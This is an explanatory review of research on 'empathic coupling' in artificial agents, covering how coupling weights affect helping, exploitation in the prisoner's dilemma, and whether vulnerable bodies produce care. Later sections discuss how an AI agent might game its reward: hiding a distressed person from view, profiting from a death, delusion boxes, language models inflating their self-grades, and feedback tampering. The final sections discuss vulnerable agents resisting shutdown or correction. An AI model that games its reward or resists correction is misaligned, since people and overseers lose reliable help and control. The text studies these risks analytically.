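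The method depends on both agents expressing their internal states in the same way. A robot has no face that droops when its battery is low, so it couldn't learn to read a tired person by studying itself. Even when the robots are identical, each one's decoder learns only from energy levels that robot has experienced. A robot that always keeps itself well charged may never learn to recognize the signs of a nearly empty battery.

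### How strong the coupling has to be

Yoshida and Man tried only one positive weight. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, varied the weight in a much simpler agent that plans with handwritten equations and doesn't learn. Sanyal also let the episode continue after the partner's death, so that ending it early couldn't create a hidden incentive.

In the first task, the actor has one piece of food, an energy level of 0.55 and a partner at 0.20. It can eat the food, pass it or do nothing. Sanyal calculated that the actor switches from eating to passing when the coupling reaches about 0.91. These are the final energy levels without coupling and with a coupling of 0.95:

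| | Actor | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling: the actor eats | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Coupling of 0.95: the actor passes | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Passing lowers the actor's energy by 0.25 and raises the partner's by the same amount. The actor therefore makes a real sacrifice, while the total energy stays the same.

The threshold is high partly because Sanyal measures distress as the unsquared shortfall from the set point. A portion of food then relieves about the same amount of distress whichever agent eats it, so the actor passes the food only if it weights the partner's distress nearly as much as its own. Squaring the shortfall would give more weight to the hungrier agent. With a set point of 0.8, for example, eating would reduce the actor's squared shortfall by about 0.07 and passing the food would reduce the partner's by about 0.24, so the actor would pass it at any coupling above about 0.28.

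In the second task, the actor starts in the middle of a corridor, with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. Without coupling, the actor fetched the food and ate it, but with coupling it carried the food past the hazard and delivered it to the partner at step 9 of 18. Coupling raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 units and lowered the actor's from 0.745 to 0.605.

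Sanyal then either switched the coupling off or fed it an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. Each change stopped the helping in both tasks. A sham procedure that left the coupling intact had no effect. Sanyal repeated each setting with 64 random seeds and got the same result every time, so chance played no part and the repeats added no further evidence.

The actor's willingness to help also depended on how much energy life in the corridor used. At low energy use, it helped at every positive coupling Sanyal tried, from 0.25 to 1, but at medium or high energy use it never helped. A coupling above 1 might have changed this, or a rescue might have been out of reach because the actor planned only ten steps ahead. A coupling weight chosen for a helper robot in a small flat may therefore not work in a large house, where getting around takes more energy.

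### Choosing the weight

The coupled drive is a weighted sum of two drives, so it has the limits of any weighted sum, and the designer has to choose a weight w that suits the units of both drives.

Giving too much weight to another agent's need makes an agent easy to exploit. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Its agents give a weight of λ to the partner's payoff and 1 − λ to their own, which is the same balance as a coupling of λ/(1 − λ).

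Two agents with λ = 0.6, a coupling of 1.5, cooperated in 95% of rounds. But when one of them met a selfish agent, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 less per round than its partner, almost the largest gap possible. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to this agent and defecting is worth 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Cooperating is therefore worth more to it whatever its partner does, so it had no reason to stop even though it could learn to predict that its partner would defect.

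The helper robot could have the same problem with someone whose needs never end. Suppose a neighbour always seems to be 10 units short of something. At w = 0.5, each unit of help earns a reward of 9.5, so the robot recharges only once its own deficit exceeds 5.25. At w = 2, it recharges only once its deficit exceeds 19.5, by which time its battery may be flat. A designer could prevent this by giving the robot's minimum charge priority over the coupled drive, or by reducing the weight for people who take advantage. Albarracin and colleagues' agents could do neither, because their weight was fixed from the start.

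No single weight works everywhere:

| Task | Coupling at which agents helped or cooperated |
|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, all three tasks | 0.5, the only positive value tested |
| Sanyal, one piece of food | Above about 0.91 |
| Sanyal, corridor with low energy costs | 0.25, the lowest positive value tested |
| Sanyal, corridor with higher energy costs | None up to 1 |
| Albarracin and colleagues, equally coupled players | About 0.67 for cooperation in half of rounds |

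### Regulation or reward?

Sanyal argues that coupling differs from a reward for helping because the planner contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. The planner scores only the actor's predicted internal state, which includes how well things are going, how agitated the actor is and how far its body is from balance. The partner's hunger affects these variables before the planner scores them.

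The equations make this distinction hard to maintain. One of the scored variables, "body-budget error", is simply the coupled distress, and it has a weight of −0.4. Its contribution to the score is therefore

−0.4 × (d_self + w·d_partner) = −0.4·d_self − 0.4w·d_partner

At a coupling of 0.95, the last term is −0.38 times the partner's distress. Adding a separate welfare term with a weight of 0.38 would have changed this part of the score by the same amount. The partner's welfare also enters the score through the other variables, since they too depend on the coupled distress. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of their study, Yoshida and Man (2024) describe coupling as a term in the agent's reward function.

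The damage tests can't settle the question either. They show that helping depends on the coupling, but an agent with a separate reward for its partner's welfare would also have stopped helping if that reward had been deleted.

Putting the partner's distress inside the actor's regulation has some effects that a separate term would not. In Sanyal's equations, the actor corrects its estimate of its own energy partly from the coupled distress, and a hungrier partner pushes that estimate up. The actor might therefore estimate that it has more energy to spare just when its partner needs help. This could make it more generous, but it could also make it collapse on the way to help. Sanyal did not test for either effect.

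The more useful distinction is between rewarding the partner's condition and rewarding the act of helping. Coupling rewards the partner's condition, wherever the coupling term appears in the equations, so the robot has no reason to hide the jug.

### What observation could have done

The design of these experiments nearly guarantees the finding that observation alone produces no helping. In Yoshida and Man's first task, eating is always the best action for the Possessor's own energy, so information about the Partner can't improve the Possessor's choice. Sanyal acknowledges that in the handwritten agent, a coupling of 0 removes the only way the partner's state could affect the score.

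Albarracin and colleagues found the same thing with agents that learned to predict their partners. At λ = 0, two agents never both cooperated. But the agents planned only one round ahead, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more reward than cooperating.

Observing a partner can matter when the partner's response affects the agent's own future. Suppose a selfish player faces a partner that plays tit-for-tat, copying the player's last move, and the player expects the partner to cooperate this round. Defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. A player that looks two rounds ahead should therefore cooperate now, and if it plans again each round, it will keep cooperating. Albarracin and colleagues found that in agents that gave some weight to their partner's outcomes (λ = 0.3), looking two rounds ahead instead of one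 raised cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner from 47% to 95%.

An uncoupled helper robot could likewise learn to look after an owner who charges it only when she feels well, but its help would stop once she could no longer charge it.

### Relief without help

A coupled agent benefits whenever its estimate of the partner's distress falls, whether or not it has helped. A robot that monitors its owner through a camera, for example, could lower its estimate by turning the camera to the wall. Cells in a growing body may face a similar incentive. According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), when a developing organ is in the wrong place, its stress signal spreads to the surrounding cells, which move aside more readily if doing so reduces the signal they receive. The signal is hard for them to ignore because it uses the same molecules as their own stress.

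In the earlier example, the owner's thirst adds 8 to the robot's drive. If relieving it takes five steps and the reward comes at the end, that reward is worth 8 × 0.9⁴, or about 5.2, when the robot sets out. If the robot counts only the distress it can see, looking away earns 8 at once. A designer can remove this incentive by having the robot keep its last estimate of the owner's thirst until it gets new evidence.

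A similar problem arises if the program removes people from the sum when they die. If the owner is 10 units short of water, which adds 50 to the drive, her death would earn the robot a reward of 50. This can't happen in Yoshida and Man's tasks, because a death ends the episode. In Sanyal's equations, a partner with no energy left still counts as fully distressed, so the actor gains no reward from the death but is left with distress it can never relieve. If the owner's condition will get worse whatever the robot does, the robot's future rewards from her drive are negative, so it may do better by switching itself off.

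The robot could also misread her. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the general problem using a "self-delusion function", which converts the true reward into the one the agent observes. An agent that can choose this function can observe a high reward regardless of the true one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward maximiser will use a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own observations, once it is sure enough that the box exists. Unlike the real world, the box always delivers the maximum reward. For a coupled robot, the equivalent would be a decoder that reads every face as contented.

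Language models can learn to overrate their own work when their grades serve as their reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models that graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward for writing summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, it still overrated its summaries, though by less.

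Yoshida and Man's design has some protection against this, because the Possessor doesn't choose what its decoder reports. The decoder learns to match the Possessor's own energy, and a reward for a contented Partner doesn't change it. But the Possessor does influence which energy levels the decoder learns from. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it "feedback tampering" when an agent influences how its reward function is trained. A capable agent might avoid ever becoming hungry partly so that its decoder never learns to recognise hunger in others. Nothing suggests that the Possessor did this, but its tasks gave it few ways to deceive itself, so they can't show whether a more capable coupled agent would choose to help.

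### Do vulnerable bodies produce care?

Some researchers make the broader claim that machines will care about others only if they have something to lose themselves. In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent agent should have its own goal of self-preservation. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) went further, arguing that preventing "sociopathic robots" requires AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. As Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio thinks an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

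A designer can program that last requirement, coupling, directly. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues more ambitiously that a vulnerable agent would develop it unaided. The agent it considers can be damaged by its surroundings and can die permanently. To survive for a long time in an unpredictable world, the agent should keep as many options open as possible, a goal the paper calls empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, and over the long run cooperation usually opens up more of them than conflict does, so the agent has reason to protect others' ability to act. The paper also suggests that an agent without full control even over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, so it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

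They cite Yoshida and Man's experiments as support, but the results count against the claim that vulnerability leads to care. Every agent in those experiments had a body that could fail, including the ones that let their partners starve. In the open field, the agents even depended on each other for rescue. Only agents that the researchers had given a coupling term helped.

The open field was still not a fair test of the long-term argument. Each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of its value, so the agents had almost no reason to keep a future rescuer alive. Agents with a higher discount factor might have behaved differently.

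Vulnerability doesn't seem necessary for cooperation either. Albarracin and colleagues' agents had no energy level and couldn't die, yet they cooperated once they gave enough weight to each other's payoffs.

The other evidence that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite comes from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022). An agent shares a simulated space with a randomly moving pet and can open or close a fence that confines the pet. The agent tries to make its own actions and the states it passes through as varied as possible. It left the fence open about half the time when only the variety of its actions counted, and almost all the time when the variety of states counted equally.

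Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this as altruism without any explicit goal concerning others, but the agent's goal already rewarded it for letting the pet roam, because the pet's location was part of the state. The weight on the variety of states acted much like a coupling weight. The goal rewarded the pet's movement rather than its welfare, so the agent would have opened the fence even if it led onto a busy road.

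Even if the long-term argument is right, care based on it is fragile. The owner who hurt her back can no longer carry the robot to its charger. A robot that helped her because she kept its options open now has less reason to help, when she needs it more. Christov-Moore and colleagues' idea that a partner can become part of the self might avoid this problem. But they tie it to how reliably the partner coordinates with the agent, and an injured person may coordinate less reliably.

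Building in vulnerability also creates a risk, because an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. They test neither claim experimentally. Coupling could increase the risk in some situations, because a robot that expects to relieve its owner's distress has a reason to stay on even when its own battery is full.

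A direct test would give two patient agents bodies that can fail permanently, make each depend on the other, and leave out any coupling. If they learned to help each other, researchers could permanently disable one and see whether the other kept feeding it.
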